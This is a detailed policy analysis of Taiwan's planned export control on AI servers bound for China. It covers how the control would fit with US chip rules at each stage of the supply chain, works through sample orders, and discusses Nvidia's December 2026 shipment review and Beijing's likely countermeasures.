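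The consent argument is convincing for TSMC, which deals directly with American suppliers and has lawyers to read the terms. It is much weaker for a reseller three sales later who signed nothing. The difficulty with the security argument is that the US now gives several reasons for the same rule. In *出口管制之法律定性衝突與國際經濟法秩序轉型*, the Taiwanese law professor 何念修 (2026) writes that one export control can count as a measure against weapons proliferation, a protection of human rights, an instrument of economic security or a trade restriction, each with its own standard of review. Drawing on EU rules on surveillance technology, 何念修 proposes that reviewers first establish what a control is for, then test whether it is proportionate, and then check whether officials followed an accountable procedure. Proportionality would be the hardest of these tests for a blanket ban on AI chips for China to meet, because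 the ban covers so many civilian buyers.

Unlike European governments in 1982, Taiwan's government accepts the American claim. After the first arrests in May 2026, the trade administration told companies that the US enforces its chip rules extraterritorially on foreign firms and that Taiwanese firms should comply, according to the Central News Agency's *台人涉違法銷售輝達晶片伺服器 經部籲業者勿違規*. Fear is part of the reason. The Control Yuan (監察院), Taiwan's government watchdog, warned in a report on chip exports that the US might retaliate if it thought Taiwan was helping China develop its technology.

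Taipei's acceptance of US rules removes the usual objection that one government is overriding another, but it doesn't give Taiwanese judges the power to jail someone for breaking them. A Taiwanese control would put the same prohibition in a law that local courts apply and an elected legislature can change. Some of that advantage would be lost if the ministry copied each new US listing.

### The chip foundry

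A foundry knows much more about how it makes a chip than about what the chip is for. TSMC's engineers know the production process, the area of each die (the bare piece of silicon) and roughly how many transistors fit on it. They may not know how many dies the customer will later join in one package. Contracts can also forbid them to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to judge even from the file, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

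Huawei got round TSMC's checks at the manufacturing stage. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US rules, but in October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had by then stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the Huawei part. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the US entity list in January 2025.

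Citing government officials, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that more than two million of these dies had reached Huawei. Even if each die had a TPP of only 4,800, the US control threshold, together they would have about 300 times the computing power of the 74 servers in the Keelung case. A month later, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a US penalty of $1 billion or more.

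BIS had already told foundries to look out for such orders. Its October 2023 guidance treated a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory in AI chips) as a warning sign. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the control threshold. The estimate is simple:

approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × die area

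A typical 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die of 450 square millimetres has about 40 billion. A dishonest customer could have ordered such a die without triggering the warning set at 50 billion transistors.

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or newer process, it must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip. The presumption does not apply if the designer is on a US list of approved companies. BIS initially listed 33, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Nor does it apply if the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed places, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. One of 24 approved packaging companies can give the same confirmation. For products without high-bandwidth memory,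 the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

BIS added a temporary category of "authorised" designers for companies based in Taiwan or in countries the US trusts, as long as they have no Chinese parent. Their foundry must report each designer's products and quantities to BIS every quarter. It must also complete a form about the customer, stating, for example, whether a freight forwarder is the final destination or whether someone seems to be overpaying.

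CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the foundry rule as a companion to the AI Diffusion Rule. The AI Diffusion Rule has since been rescinded, but the foundry rule remains in place with amendments. Authorised status was due to become harder to get in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer must have applied for approved status to be authorised, and the application extends its authorised status for only 180 days. BIS expected the extra months to allow about 20 more designers to be approved.

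According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule then gave foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The change covers designers in countries that need a US licence for AI chips, a group that now includes Singapore and Malaysia, so a shell company there can no longer rely so easily on a packager's transistor count.

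It is harder to tell how strictly BIS applies any of this. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called for the foundry rule to be enforced, which suggests that the member thinks it has not been.

These checks don't catch buyers who lie about a server, only designers who lie about a chip. Every chip in the Keelung case would have passed, because Nvidia is an approved designer and TSMC has no reason to ask where Nvidia's customers will install the chips.

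Taiwan would still benefit from its own control here. Taiwanese prosecutors had no export offence to charge over the dies sent to Sophgo, whereas the planned control would make it a crime to send such dies to China without a permit. The notice should expressly cover unpackaged dies, since a defence lawyer would otherwise argue that a bare die is not yet a chip.

### Packaging

The packaging company is the first to handle the whole product. Its engineers know how many dies and transistors the package contains and whether it includes high-bandwidth memory. A foundry that sends its dies elsewhere for packaging has to ask for this information. BIS describes a customer who orders a die just under the limit from a foundry, then pays another company to combine it with others into a far more powerful product.

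Like the foundry, a packager relies on the designer to say who the customer is, so it knows no more than the foundry about the eventual user. This is why Washington has become less willing to take packagers' word. The South Korean daily ETNews, in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), reports that the November rule sharply cut back the fast track through approved packagers to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through shell companies in third countries. The newspaper expects the change to cost South Korean foundries and packagers business.

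Packaging is a convenient stage for Taiwan to start a record of AI chips, because few companies can package the top ones and TSMC does much of this work on the island. If packagers registered each finished chip's serial number, officials could later trace a server found in Shenzhen to the company that bought its chips. The registry would shorten investigations, though it would not stop any shipment by itself.

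### Server assembly

A server maker has the most complete technical information about the machine, including the model, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, the server's own serial number, and its power supply and cooling. A trade official with this data could check a permit application for 64 servers against the factory's record of 64 serial numbers. The maker can also load software before delivery and refuse to repair a machine that is found in the wrong place.

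A server maker often knows much less about the buyer than about the goods, unless a cloud company orders machines for its own data centre. A permit officer should therefore treat the maker's declaration as good evidence of what the goods are and ask for separate evidence of who will use them.

### The distributor

The distributor has the best chance of noticing that a sale makes no sense, because it negotiates with the buyer, receives the money and can ask for the lease on the data centre. In the Keelung case, those records would have exposed the buyer. But the distributor also wants the sale, and Albatron's chief executive is among the accused.

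In July 2026, after the May arrests and the June expansion of the entity list, the legal bureau of the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, responded by advising the government to carry out its checks earlier. 台灣大紀元 reported that the aim was to stop strategic goods from reaching forbidden destinations indirectly. A second article, *防堵第三地轉運 法制局籲建交易前管理制度*, describes the proposal as a management system that would apply before the transaction.

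The advice is sound, because by the time a diverted server reaches the port, the participants have already forged the papers and paid each other. Evidence about the buyer is easiest to test while the seller still has the goods. Deciding how much of the trade to examine is harder. If officials had to approve every contract before signature, they would spend much of their time on deals that later fell through, and customers in a hurry would buy from factories in Mexico or the US instead.

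A lighter option would be a notification duty, requiring distributors to report orders above a set number of servers, the source of the money, the address and the power supply there. Officials would have a fixed number of days to object. For an order delivered in stages, they could inspect the first machines before the seller released the rest. The threshold should count all orders from connected buyers together, or a buyer would split one order among several companies to stay below it.

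### Customs

Customs officers are the first officials in this chain with both physical access to the goods and the legal power to hold them. They have the declared description, value, weight, exporter and consignee, and they can open a crate and read a serial number. But they cannot tell from the crate who will run the server, and the consignee may be a company registered the week before.

In an April 2026 case summary, the Control Yuan described a database that helps officers recognise controlled goods. The economy ministry had the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a state-backed laboratory, build it from about 20 years of the institute's identification work. The database went into use in February 2024, and a year later the ministry added a filter that customs had asked for.

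The Control Yuan closed that inquiry on 8 April 2026, six weeks before the first arrests in the Keelung case. The database may still be a good tool for checking whether a product needs a permit, but officers look up the product named on the form, so a server relabelled as an ordinary computer gets past the search. In May the economy ministry warned exporters against swapping goods or changing labels to avoid inspection. Officers would do better to compare weight and declared value as well. An eight-chip AI server weighs well over 100 kilograms and costs around half a million dollars, so it is hard to pass off as office equipment.

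Customs officers cannot open every shipment. Taiwan exports about $800 million of data-processing machines a day, so holding the whole category for one day would delay that much merchandise. With a database of permits and serial numbers, officers could check each server's number and release only those whose numbers match a permit.

### The site where the server runs

Inspectors at the data centre can check whether the servers are there and working, which nobody further up the supply chain can do. The staged inspection in the Keelung case shows that the reliability of a visit depends on the inspectors. A visit also covers only one day. The owner can sell the servers the following week, or keep them and rent them to a Chinese company. An inspector would have to discover the rental from contracts and network records.

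Taiwanese and US officials need permission to enter a building in Johor or Osaka, whereas the host government has the authority to inspect it. Malaysia said on 12 November 2026 that it was considering a law to supervise data-centre operations and the use of high-performance chips, iNews24 reported, citing Reuters. If the law passes, Taiwan could make its permits conditional on registration with the Malaysian regulator, which would be cheaper and less likely to cause offence than sending its own inspectors.

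Location verification could replace some of these visits. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the AI chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves that this particular chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

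maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a server is meant to be in Johor, just across the water from Singapore. If it replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Someone hiding a server's location can delay its reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the server is near Singapore. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested.

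The method is harder to use for servers that are supposed to stay in Taiwan. Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, is about 250 kilometres from Taipei, so the test would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds and landmarks close to each data centre. The test also fails if someone extracts the chip's key, and it cannot locate a server that its owner has disconnected from the internet. Regulators would have to treat a long loss of contact as a reason to investigate. The test also does not identify the customer renting the chip.

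In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in its replies to Nvidia's servers. The software was to be available first for Blackwell chips, which include the B300. Installation is optional, so the software is useful to a cloud company tracking its own machines, but smugglers would not install it. A seller could make regular replies from the chips a condition of the warranty and of later deliveries. In the Keelung case, the first two servers would then have had to reply from Taiwan before Super Micro released the next 64.

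As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the bipartisan Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to have a location check within 180 days of enactment and companies to tell BIS about credible signs of diversion. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of bipartisan bills to close what members saw as loopholes in the chip rules, despite likely objections from the White House and industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). Taiwan could act without waiting for Congress by making location checks a permit condition, though it would need Nvidia's cooperation.

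US investigators have also used a cruder method, hiding tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers, according to an August 2025 Reuters report. A tracker can prove where one suspicious shipment went, but smugglers who know about the practice can search the packaging.

### What a control in Taiwan cannot cover

An export rule doesn't apply to a sale inside Taiwan to a false end user, as in the Keelung case. To cover such sales, Taiwan would probably need a new statute on domestic sales of AI servers, because the Foreign Trade Act covers cross-border trade. The notification duty for distributors would probably need a new statute too if it covered domestic orders.

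Taiwan also has little legal power over goods resold after a lawful export. Suppose a Malaysian company that honestly bought 50 servers later sells them to a dealer in Shenzhen. Neither has done anything in Taiwan. Even a Taiwanese citizen who arranged the resale from Kuala Lumpur would probably escape prosecution in Taiwan. Article 7 of Taiwan's Criminal Code applies to most crimes by citizens abroad only if the minimum sentence is at least three years, and Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act has no such minimum. The proposed Article 13-2 mentions resale through third places, so its drafters should say whether it covers acts committed entirely abroad.

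Taiwanese officials can refuse further permits to a buyer that resells its servers. That would hurt a data-centre operator that needs new machines every year, but not a company that only buys once. US law is stronger here because it also covers the resale.

The remaining gap is servers that Taiwanese companies assemble abroad. These servers never pass through Taiwanese customs, although their chips and boards may have. The gap would widen if the control drove assembly out of Taiwan.

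### Whether assembly would move away

Opponents of strict controls argue that they would drive away the factories they are meant to supervise. Permits take time, and a manufacturer with plants in several countries can send its next order to one that doesn't need a permit. Taiwan would then lose both jobs and the ability to monitor the trade. Leaders in Taipei have expressed discomfort about restricting the industry, which has made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world, according to The Business Times (2026).

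Server assembly is moving overseas, but the timing suggests causes other than Taiwan's planned controls. Nvidia announced in April 2025 that Foxconn and Wistron would build AI supercomputers in Texas, more than a year before Taiwan's plan was reported. Customers in the US want machines built near their data centres, and US tariffs favour this. The Taiwanese forecasters who expect more overseas assembly also attribute it to demand for computing capacity abroad.

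The new plants would not free an exporter from controls either. A factory in Texas is under direct US jurisdiction, with American agents nearby. Manufacturers with plants in Thailand or Malaysia have had to consider US licences since November 2026, and Gigabyte's paused orders for Southeast Asia show that moving there also brings delays. Mexico is easier, but servers assembled there are still subject to US rules. A manufacturer that already obeys those rules would have little reason to build a factory abroad just to avoid the extra Taiwanese paperwork.

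None of this rules out an effect from a Taiwanese control. Permit times are not yet known, and the large manufacturers could shift orders to plants they already have abroad. A two-day delay would hardly matter to a customer who has waited months for chips, but a six-week delay would. The pressure would be strongest on small orders through distributors, since multi-shipment permits could cover large customers.

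A control list limited to finished servers would encourage companies to move assembly abroad, because they could send boards to Mexico without a permit. Listing chips and boards too would remove that incentive, but it would require permits for routine shipments between a manufacturer's own factories. A three-year permit for named plants could cover these shipments, on condition that each plant reports the serial numbers and buyers of the servers it assembles from Taiwanese boards. Officials in Taipei would then have a record of servers that never passed through Taiwan.

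## Taking one shipment through both licensing systems

Once the planned control applies, a Taiwanese server maker will have to meet Taiwanese and US requirements separately before exporting a B300 server. The procedure below assumes that the ministry lists AI servers for all destinations and makes China, including Hong Kong and Macau, a restricted region for them. If the ministry's notice differs, only the Taiwanese part of the procedure would change.

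### The procedure, step by step

| Step | What the maker must do today | What the plan would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify the server | Compare it with the US entries for AI chips and servers, and with Taiwan's older entries for fast computers and encryption | Compare it with Taiwan's new entry |
| 2. Identify the end user and its parent | Establish the place of use, the ultimate parent and any large remote customers for US purposes; check Taiwan's entity list | Declare the end user of every AI server to the trade administration |
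| 3. Get the US licence | Apply to BIS if the destination, the owner or the remote customers require it | Nothing |
| 4. Get the Taiwanese permit | Apply only if the server meets an older entry or the buyer is on the entity list | Apply for every AI server, unless the ministry waives the permit |
| 5. Ship | File an export declaration with Taiwanese customs | Present a permit that matches the goods |
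| 6. Confirm delivery | Meet any conditions in the US licence; for goods already on Taiwan's list, show on request where they ended up | Do the same for every AI server |
| 7. Keep records | Five years under US rules, and under Taiwan's for goods already on its list | Five years for every AI server under Taiwan's rules too |

An exporter can use one data sheet for both classifications if the sheet lists each chip's TPP and performance density for the US entries, and the server's 64-bit speed and encryption features for Taiwan's older entries.

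The end-user file takes more work. A careful maker would collect company-registry extracts tracing the buyer's ownership up to its ultimate parent, the lease and power contract for the data centre, and evidence that the buyer is paying with its own money. If the buyer rents out computing power, the maker also needs to identify its large customers. The maker already needs most of this to comply with US law, and the same file could support the Taiwanese application.

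The delay depends on whether the two governments review a shipment in turn or at the same time. A 1995 executive order gives US agencies 90 days to settle a licence application or refer it to the president, though the clock can stop while officials wait for information. If BIS took 60 days and Taipei then took 15, the exporter would wait 75 days, compared with 60 if both reviewed the shipment at once. Taipei could allow this by accepting applications before BIS decides and issuing permits that take effect only when the US licence arrives. For a shipment that needs no US licence, the maker could attach a short note explaining why, which Taiwanese officials could check against the declared end user.

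US authorities receive no export declaration when a server flies from Taoyuan to Kuala Lumpur, because their filing system covers goods leaving the United States. The Taiwanese declaration may be the only official record made at departure. If it includes serial numbers, investigators in Taiwan or the United States can later trace a server to its shipment.

Delivery checks should continue after the servers arrive. US rules forbid a company to service goods it knows were diverted, so the maker's repair department needs access to the delivery file. If a customer in Shenzhen asks for a spare part for a server delivered to Osaka, the department can detect the diversion by checking the serial number against the file. The five-year US record-keeping period also restarts if the maker learns of a later reexport or diversion.

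### Four orders

The four orders below assume that no party is on either country's entity list.

| Order | US answer | Taiwan's answer today | Taiwan's answer under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 B300 servers for a Chinese company in Shanghai | Licence needed; BIS will almost certainly refuse | Permit needed only if an older entry applies; no prison term for shipping without one | Permit needed; up to five years in prison for shipping without one |
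| 20 B300 servers for a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia | Licence needed; BIS will almost certainly refuse | The same as for Shanghai | Permit needed; a fine or trading ban for shipping without one |
| 24 B300 servers for a Taiwanese company in Taipei, which may resell them | No licence, unless the seller knows they are going somewhere that requires one | No permit for the sale | No permit for the sale; the buyer needs one if it exports them |
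| 125 H200 servers for a Chinese company, with a US licence | Allowed by way of the United States | Permit needed only if an older entry applies | Depends on how Taipei treats US licences |

#### The Chinese company in Shanghai

Both governments would probably refuse this order, but Taiwan would need its own reason. A Taiwanese exporter can challenge a refused permit through an administrative appeal and then in court, and officials would have a weak case if their only reason was that BIS had also refused. Their case would be stronger if they published a policy of refusing permits to export chips above the threshold to China and based it on national security, one of the purposes in Article 13.

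Suppose instead that officials judged a buyer harmless, such as a children's hospital in Chengdu, and issued the permit. The maker still could not ship without breaking US law and risking its supply of Nvidia chips. A small trader might wrongly assume the permit is all it needs to ship, so the permit should state that it does not replace a US licence. Taiwan's government has to decide whether to examine such applications individually. Individual review would be fairer to civilian buyers, but it would seldom lead to a shipment while the US rules remain in force.

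#### The Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia

This order needs a US licence for two separate reasons, the Malaysian address and the Chinese parent. The 12 million TPP limit for computing power rented to Chinese companies doesn't apply when the data centre itself has a Chinese owner, so the order isn't exempt even though its twenty B300 servers have a combined TPP of only about 8.6 million.

The two systems could easily produce different decisions here. The end user named on a Taiwanese form might be a company registered in Kuala Lumpur with a real building and power supply. If Taiwanese officials looked only at the destination, they could approve a sale that BIS would refuse, even though the application was truthful and the servers stayed where the permit said.

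Taipei would therefore have to decide whether to consider who owns the buyer. If it wants to match US practice, the ministry should ask for the buyer's ultimate parent company on the application form, and should say that its permit decisions treat a Chinese-owned data centre abroad like a buyer in China. The penalties would still differ. Malaysia is not a restricted region, so a maker that shipped there without a permit would face a fine or a trading ban in Taiwan, while a wilful violation of the US rules carries up to 20 years in prison.

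A Malaysian-owned data centre that rents capacity to a Chinese company would be a harder case for Taipei. BIS reviews those applications case by case and can attach conditions about remote users. Taiwanese officials have no comparable rule, and a permit that did not cover the rental would add little to the US licence. The simplest course would be to require compliance with the US conditions in the Taiwanese permit, so that a breach would give Taipei grounds to refuse the operator's next order.

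#### The Taiwanese buyer who may resell

Neither government requires a licence for an honest sale to a Taiwanese-owned company that will run the servers in Taipei. If the seller thinks the servers will very probably go to China, US rules require a licence even though the first delivery is within Taipei. Taiwanese export law places no duty on the seller until someone exports the servers, although the seller could be liable for knowingly helping with an illegal export.

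A maker that follows only Taiwanese law could therefore complete a sale that US law forbids. To satisfy BIS, it should resolve its doubts before delivery, and its contract can include a right to inspect the servers.

Taipei would have to decide whether to seek a new statute on domestic sales. Meanwhile, export applicants already submit transaction documents, so the trade administration could ask a reseller for its original purchase contract and the end-user statement it gave the maker. These would expose a contradiction like the one in the Keelung case. This check would catch only resellers who apply for a permit, but under the plan, anyone who didn't apply would have to get the servers past customs without one.

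#### The sale to China that Washington has licensed

The required route through an American laboratory is lawful under US rules but awkward under Taiwan's rules. The exporter declares a shipment to a friendly country while knowing that the end user is in China, much as in the detours that the new crime is meant to cover.

If Article 27 covers goods sent to China through Japan, it could also cover goods sent through the United States. A server maker that used a waiver to ship to the United States without a Taiwanese permit might then be committing a crime in Taiwan, even though Washington had approved the sale. The ministry should settle this in the notice and not leave it to a prosecutor.

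Taiwan could refuse permits for server sales to China that the United States has licensed. That would make its controls stricter than the American ones and reduce US revenue from the 25% fee on these sales, while Taiwan wants favourable tariffs on its chips. Or it could exempt any shipment with a US licence, but officials would then have to accept each American decision without seeing the evidence. A better option is to require a permit that names the Chinese end user, and to grant it when the exporter supplies the US licence and agrees to send the laboratory report and proof of delivery. Taiwan would then have a record of every licensed server and could still refuse a permit in exceptional cases.

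The permit should also lapse if BIS revokes the licence. Servers already in the United States would be under American control, but stopping those still in Taiwan would require a Taiwanese order.

### How the two governments share the work

Taiwan's economy ministry said on 6 December that it was working with US authorities to investigate AI servers that may have reached China illegally through third countries, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Taiwan working with US to investigate transshipment of AI servers to China* (2026). Stan reported that the ministry is also helping prosecutors with cases already under judicial investigation. The ministry gave no details, so it is unclear whether investigators from the two countries work on the same cases or mainly share leads.

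The Keelung investigation depended on US law from early on, although the charges did not. Taiwanese prosecutors said in May that they were investigating servers sent to China, Hong Kong and Macau in violation of US export controls, according to Digital Journal's *Taiwan raids tech firms in China AI chip smuggling probe* (2026).

The ministry's 18 briefings for companies in 2026 are a more routine form of cooperation. Taiwanese officials use them to teach exporters to follow American rules that the officials cannot enforce. The number of briefings is weak evidence that they work. A smuggler is unlikely to attend, but the briefings may help a small distributor that has never had to identify a customer's ultimate parent company.

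Permit decisions would require a different kind of exchange from the 2002 agreement on legal assistance, which helps with evidence in criminal cases. A permit officer needs a quick answer about a transaction that nobody yet suspects. The exporter can supply its own copy of a US licence, but a dishonest exporter can forge one. BIS could guard against this by confirming the licence number, quantity and end user on request. In return, Taiwan could send BIS the serial numbers and declared consignees of exported servers. Neither government has announced such an arrangement, and without one, Taiwanese officials would rely on the applicant for proof of what Washington had approved.

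The public broadcaster PTS reported on 8 December that some in Taiwan's technology industry want the government to certify supply chains as "non-red", meaning free of Chinese involvement, so that companies have a standard to follow. A certificate could spare well-run companies from answering the same questions for every order. It could also fail as Nvidia's approved-customer list did in the Keelung case. Certified companies should still have to identify the end user of each large order, and their certificates should expire.

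### Nvidia's review and the server makers in December 2026

Nvidia also has to approve some sales, and its decisions have been delaying lawful orders. The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Super Micro told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. The halt came a week after BIS began requiring licences for the four countries, and it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

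On 4 December Nvidia disclosed a review of shipments in Taiwan in a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission explaining why its quarterly report would be late. The company is re-evaluating whether certain shipments of controlled products complied with US rules, as well as any effects on its accounting, financial reporting and internal controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). The review is not an admission that any shipment broke the rules, but an unlawful sale can affect the accounts by leading to a fine or the loss of a customer.

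The same notice gives some reason to doubt Nvidia's earlier checks. The company said it "did not design and maintain an effective control environment" because senior managers had set a poor example. That finding concerns financial reporting and followed managers' failure to disclose personal relationships, so it doesn't show that export checks failed. But Nvidia is also investigating a former executive's relationship with a former sales leader at Super Micro, whose staff are supposed to join Nvidia's in inspecting large buyers. *Nvidia misses 10-Q deadline after finding ‘material weaknesses’ in controls* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investigation independent directors opened on 8 November now covers possible breaches of export control rules.

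Asus responded to the reported request for a pause in shipments by saying that its server business and deliveries were continuing under the applicable rules, and Compal said its operations were normal, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026). Stan reported that both companies made these statements in stock exchange filings, so they carry more weight than anonymous accounts of what Nvidia wanted. However, neither statement, as reported, rules out a request from Nvidia, because a company can operate normally while some of its orders are on hold.

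Gigabyte's orders for Southeast Asia are paused because the company is waiting for export licences, 商傳媒 reported. A pause for Nvidia's review could also affect orders that need no licence or already have one.

Taiwan's government seemed to know little about the wider effect. Kung Ming-hsin, the economy minister, told reporters on 8 December that he had not heard of delayed shipments and that the US side, at least, had not told him of any, according to PTS. The next day he told the legislature that he did not know how long the review would take and that his ministry would stay in close contact with Washington, SETN reported. The ministry could find out how much trade is held up more quickly from server makers than from US officials, by asking each large maker how many servers it has on hold, where they are going and why.

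At the same session, the legislator Hsieh Yi-fong said that NT$970 billion (about $30 billion) of trade in high-end servers and chips for Southeast Asia and Brazil was at risk. Taiwan's exports of data-processing machines to the whole world averaged about $24 billion a month in the first eight months of 2026, so Hsieh's figure is far too large to be the value of goods held up since the US rule began three weeks earlier. It may be closer to a year's trade with those countries.

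Hsieh's warning about lawful customers is more convincing. If Nvidia re-examines orders it has already approved, a maker that checked its buyer properly has to wait along with one that didn't. Jason Chen, chairman of the computer maker Acer, partly disagrees, telling PTS that US supervision had never relaxed and that companies already checking their customers would feel little effect. That is plausible for the licence rules, because those companies have their documents ready, but less so for a review by Nvidia, which can hold back chips however good the documents are.

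The delays cost small suppliers more than large manufacturers. At 5% annual interest, keeping a finished $500,000 B300 server in a warehouse for a month costs about $2,100, which a large manufacturer can absorb. But a company that makes cooling parts or power supplies may have to pay its own bills before the server maker pays for the parts, and Hsieh warned that such companies could run short of cash. Kung promised to look into the situation of both the small suppliers and the large manufacturers.

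Investors were alarmed at first, and Taiwan's main stock index fell 5.1% on 7 December, the first trading day after Nvidia's notice, according to Stan. The notice also disclosed management failures at Nvidia, so the fall is a poor measure of what export checks cost. Forecasts for the industry remained strong, and PTS reported that the Industrial Technology Research Institute expects output of electronics and information products to grow by 19.9% in 2027.

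All this happened before Taiwan had its own export control. If the control begins as early as February 2027, it will coincide with the deadline for existing data centres with large Chinese customers to obtain US licences. Server makers would then be gathering documents for Taipei, BIS and Nvidia at the same time. The ministry could ease this by accepting applications before the control begins and setting a deadline for its own decisions, but it cannot set one for Nvidia.

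## How China is likely to respond

By early December 2026, Chinese officials had condemned Taiwan's planned control several times without naming a countermeasure. China has several available and has used most of them against Taiwan since 2021. Some would do China little harm but would hardly affect the companies that make AI servers. Measures strong enough to hurt those companies would also do China significant harm.

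### What officials and state media have said

China first responded officially on 17 June, eight days after Bloomberg reported the plan. Chen Binhua, a spokesman for the Taiwan Affairs Office, accused Taipei of trying to abuse judicial measures to disrupt supply chains and predicted that Taiwan's own chip industry would suffer. He then invited Taiwanese businesses to invest on the mainland, according to Xinhua. In the Chinese text carried by China Today, *台当局拟严管AI芯片输入大陆 国台办回应* (2026), Chen used a word that means roughly "deranged", which Xinhua's English version softened to "recklessly", but neither version contains a threat.

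The office has since repeated this position. On 28 October a spokesperson called the suppression of Chinese technology companies the real source of risk in the chip supply chain, Sputnik reported. Asked about the plan on 4 November, another spokesperson, Zhu Fenglian, said that such controls obstruct normal business and that blockades would never halt China's progress. She also urged companies on both sides of the strait to cooperate more, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S.* (2026). On 2 December Zhu accused Taiwan's ruling party of letting the US drain the island's industry, according to *民进党当局持续“跪美卖台” 牺牲台产业利益* (2026) by the state broadcaster CCTV. She was referring to TSMC's reported plan to invest $22.6 billion in Texas, so the accusation adds little on export controls.

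Commentators in state media go further than the officials. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Global Times that the control would have "catastrophic consequences" for Taiwan's chip industry. Such remarks don't commit the government to anything, and they are hard to reconcile with TSMC's sales. According to the same article, customers in mainland China accounted for only 7% of the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Much of that business would remain lawful.

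Beijing has used stronger language about Washington. On 17 November Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the new US chip rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for a state applying its laws abroad. China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests, according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion': Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). The officials who spoke about Taiwan's plan made no such promise in these reports. This is at most a weak sign of restraint, because Chen began his answer with "If the reports were true", and Beijing has little reason to announce a punishment before Taiwan has published a rule.

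### The reaction to the Huawei and SMIC listing

The closest precedent is Taiwan's decision in June 2025 to put Huawei and SMIC on its entity list. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that Taipei's "kneeling" to the US would only damage Taiwan, The Straits Times reported. On 9 July the Chinese commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese organisations. They were the first Taiwanese firms on its export control list, according to Trivium China's *Beijing adds eight Taiwanese firms to dual-use export control list* (2025).

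The ministry said it listed the eight because they had deliberately cooperated with "Taiwan independence" forces, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adds 8 Taiwan entities to export control list* (2025). It did not mention Huawei. Chang Wu-ueh, director of a centre for cross-strait relations at Tamkang University, thought there were three causes: the chip listing, Taiwan's annual military exercises and China's wish to signal its opposition to independence. Wu Se-chih, a consultant at Taiwan Thinktank, pointed instead to speeches by President Lai, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan unfazed as China puts 8 Taiwanese firms on export control list* (2025). The link to Huawei is plausible but unproven.

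The targets included an aircraft maker, several shipbuilders and the state institute that develops Taiwan's weapons. They bought little from China. One shipbuilder, CSBC, called the Chinese share of its supply chain "extremely small", and another, Lungteh, said it could easily replace its Chinese parts. Wu called the measure "more superficial than substantive", which seems right. If this was the answer to the Huawei listing, Beijing chose companies it could punish with almost no harm to either side.

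### Listing more companies or officials

The legal basis for such a ban is China's Export Control Law, together with its regulations on dual-use goods. The commerce ministry used these and similar powers often in the summer of 2026:

| Date | Targets | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 10 US companies | Reply to a US list of "Chinese military companies" |
| 29 June | 40 Japanese organisations | Japan's "neo-militarism" |
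| 24 July | 14 EU organisations | National security and non-proliferation |
| 5 August | 6 US organisations | Support for US sanctions over Xinjiang |

China added 70 organisations to its export control list in just over six weeks, according to 香港中通社's *中方將10家美國實體列入出口管制管控名單* (2026), Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026), a notice from China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). Chinese officials use the list so often that they would find it easy to use on Taiwan again.

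The Japanese case shows how the ministry varies the severity of its measures. It put 20 organisations on the export control list, which bars Chinese exporters from selling them dual-use goods and anyone abroad from passing on such goods of Chinese origin to them. It put another 20 on a watch list because it could not verify who used the goods or for what. Exports to these organisations remain possible but face stricter review. The two measures, Announcements 27 and 28 (Thomson Reuters, *China adds japanese entities to export control and watch lists*, 2026), followed an earlier round in February (Liu, Ding and Xing, *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list*, 2026).

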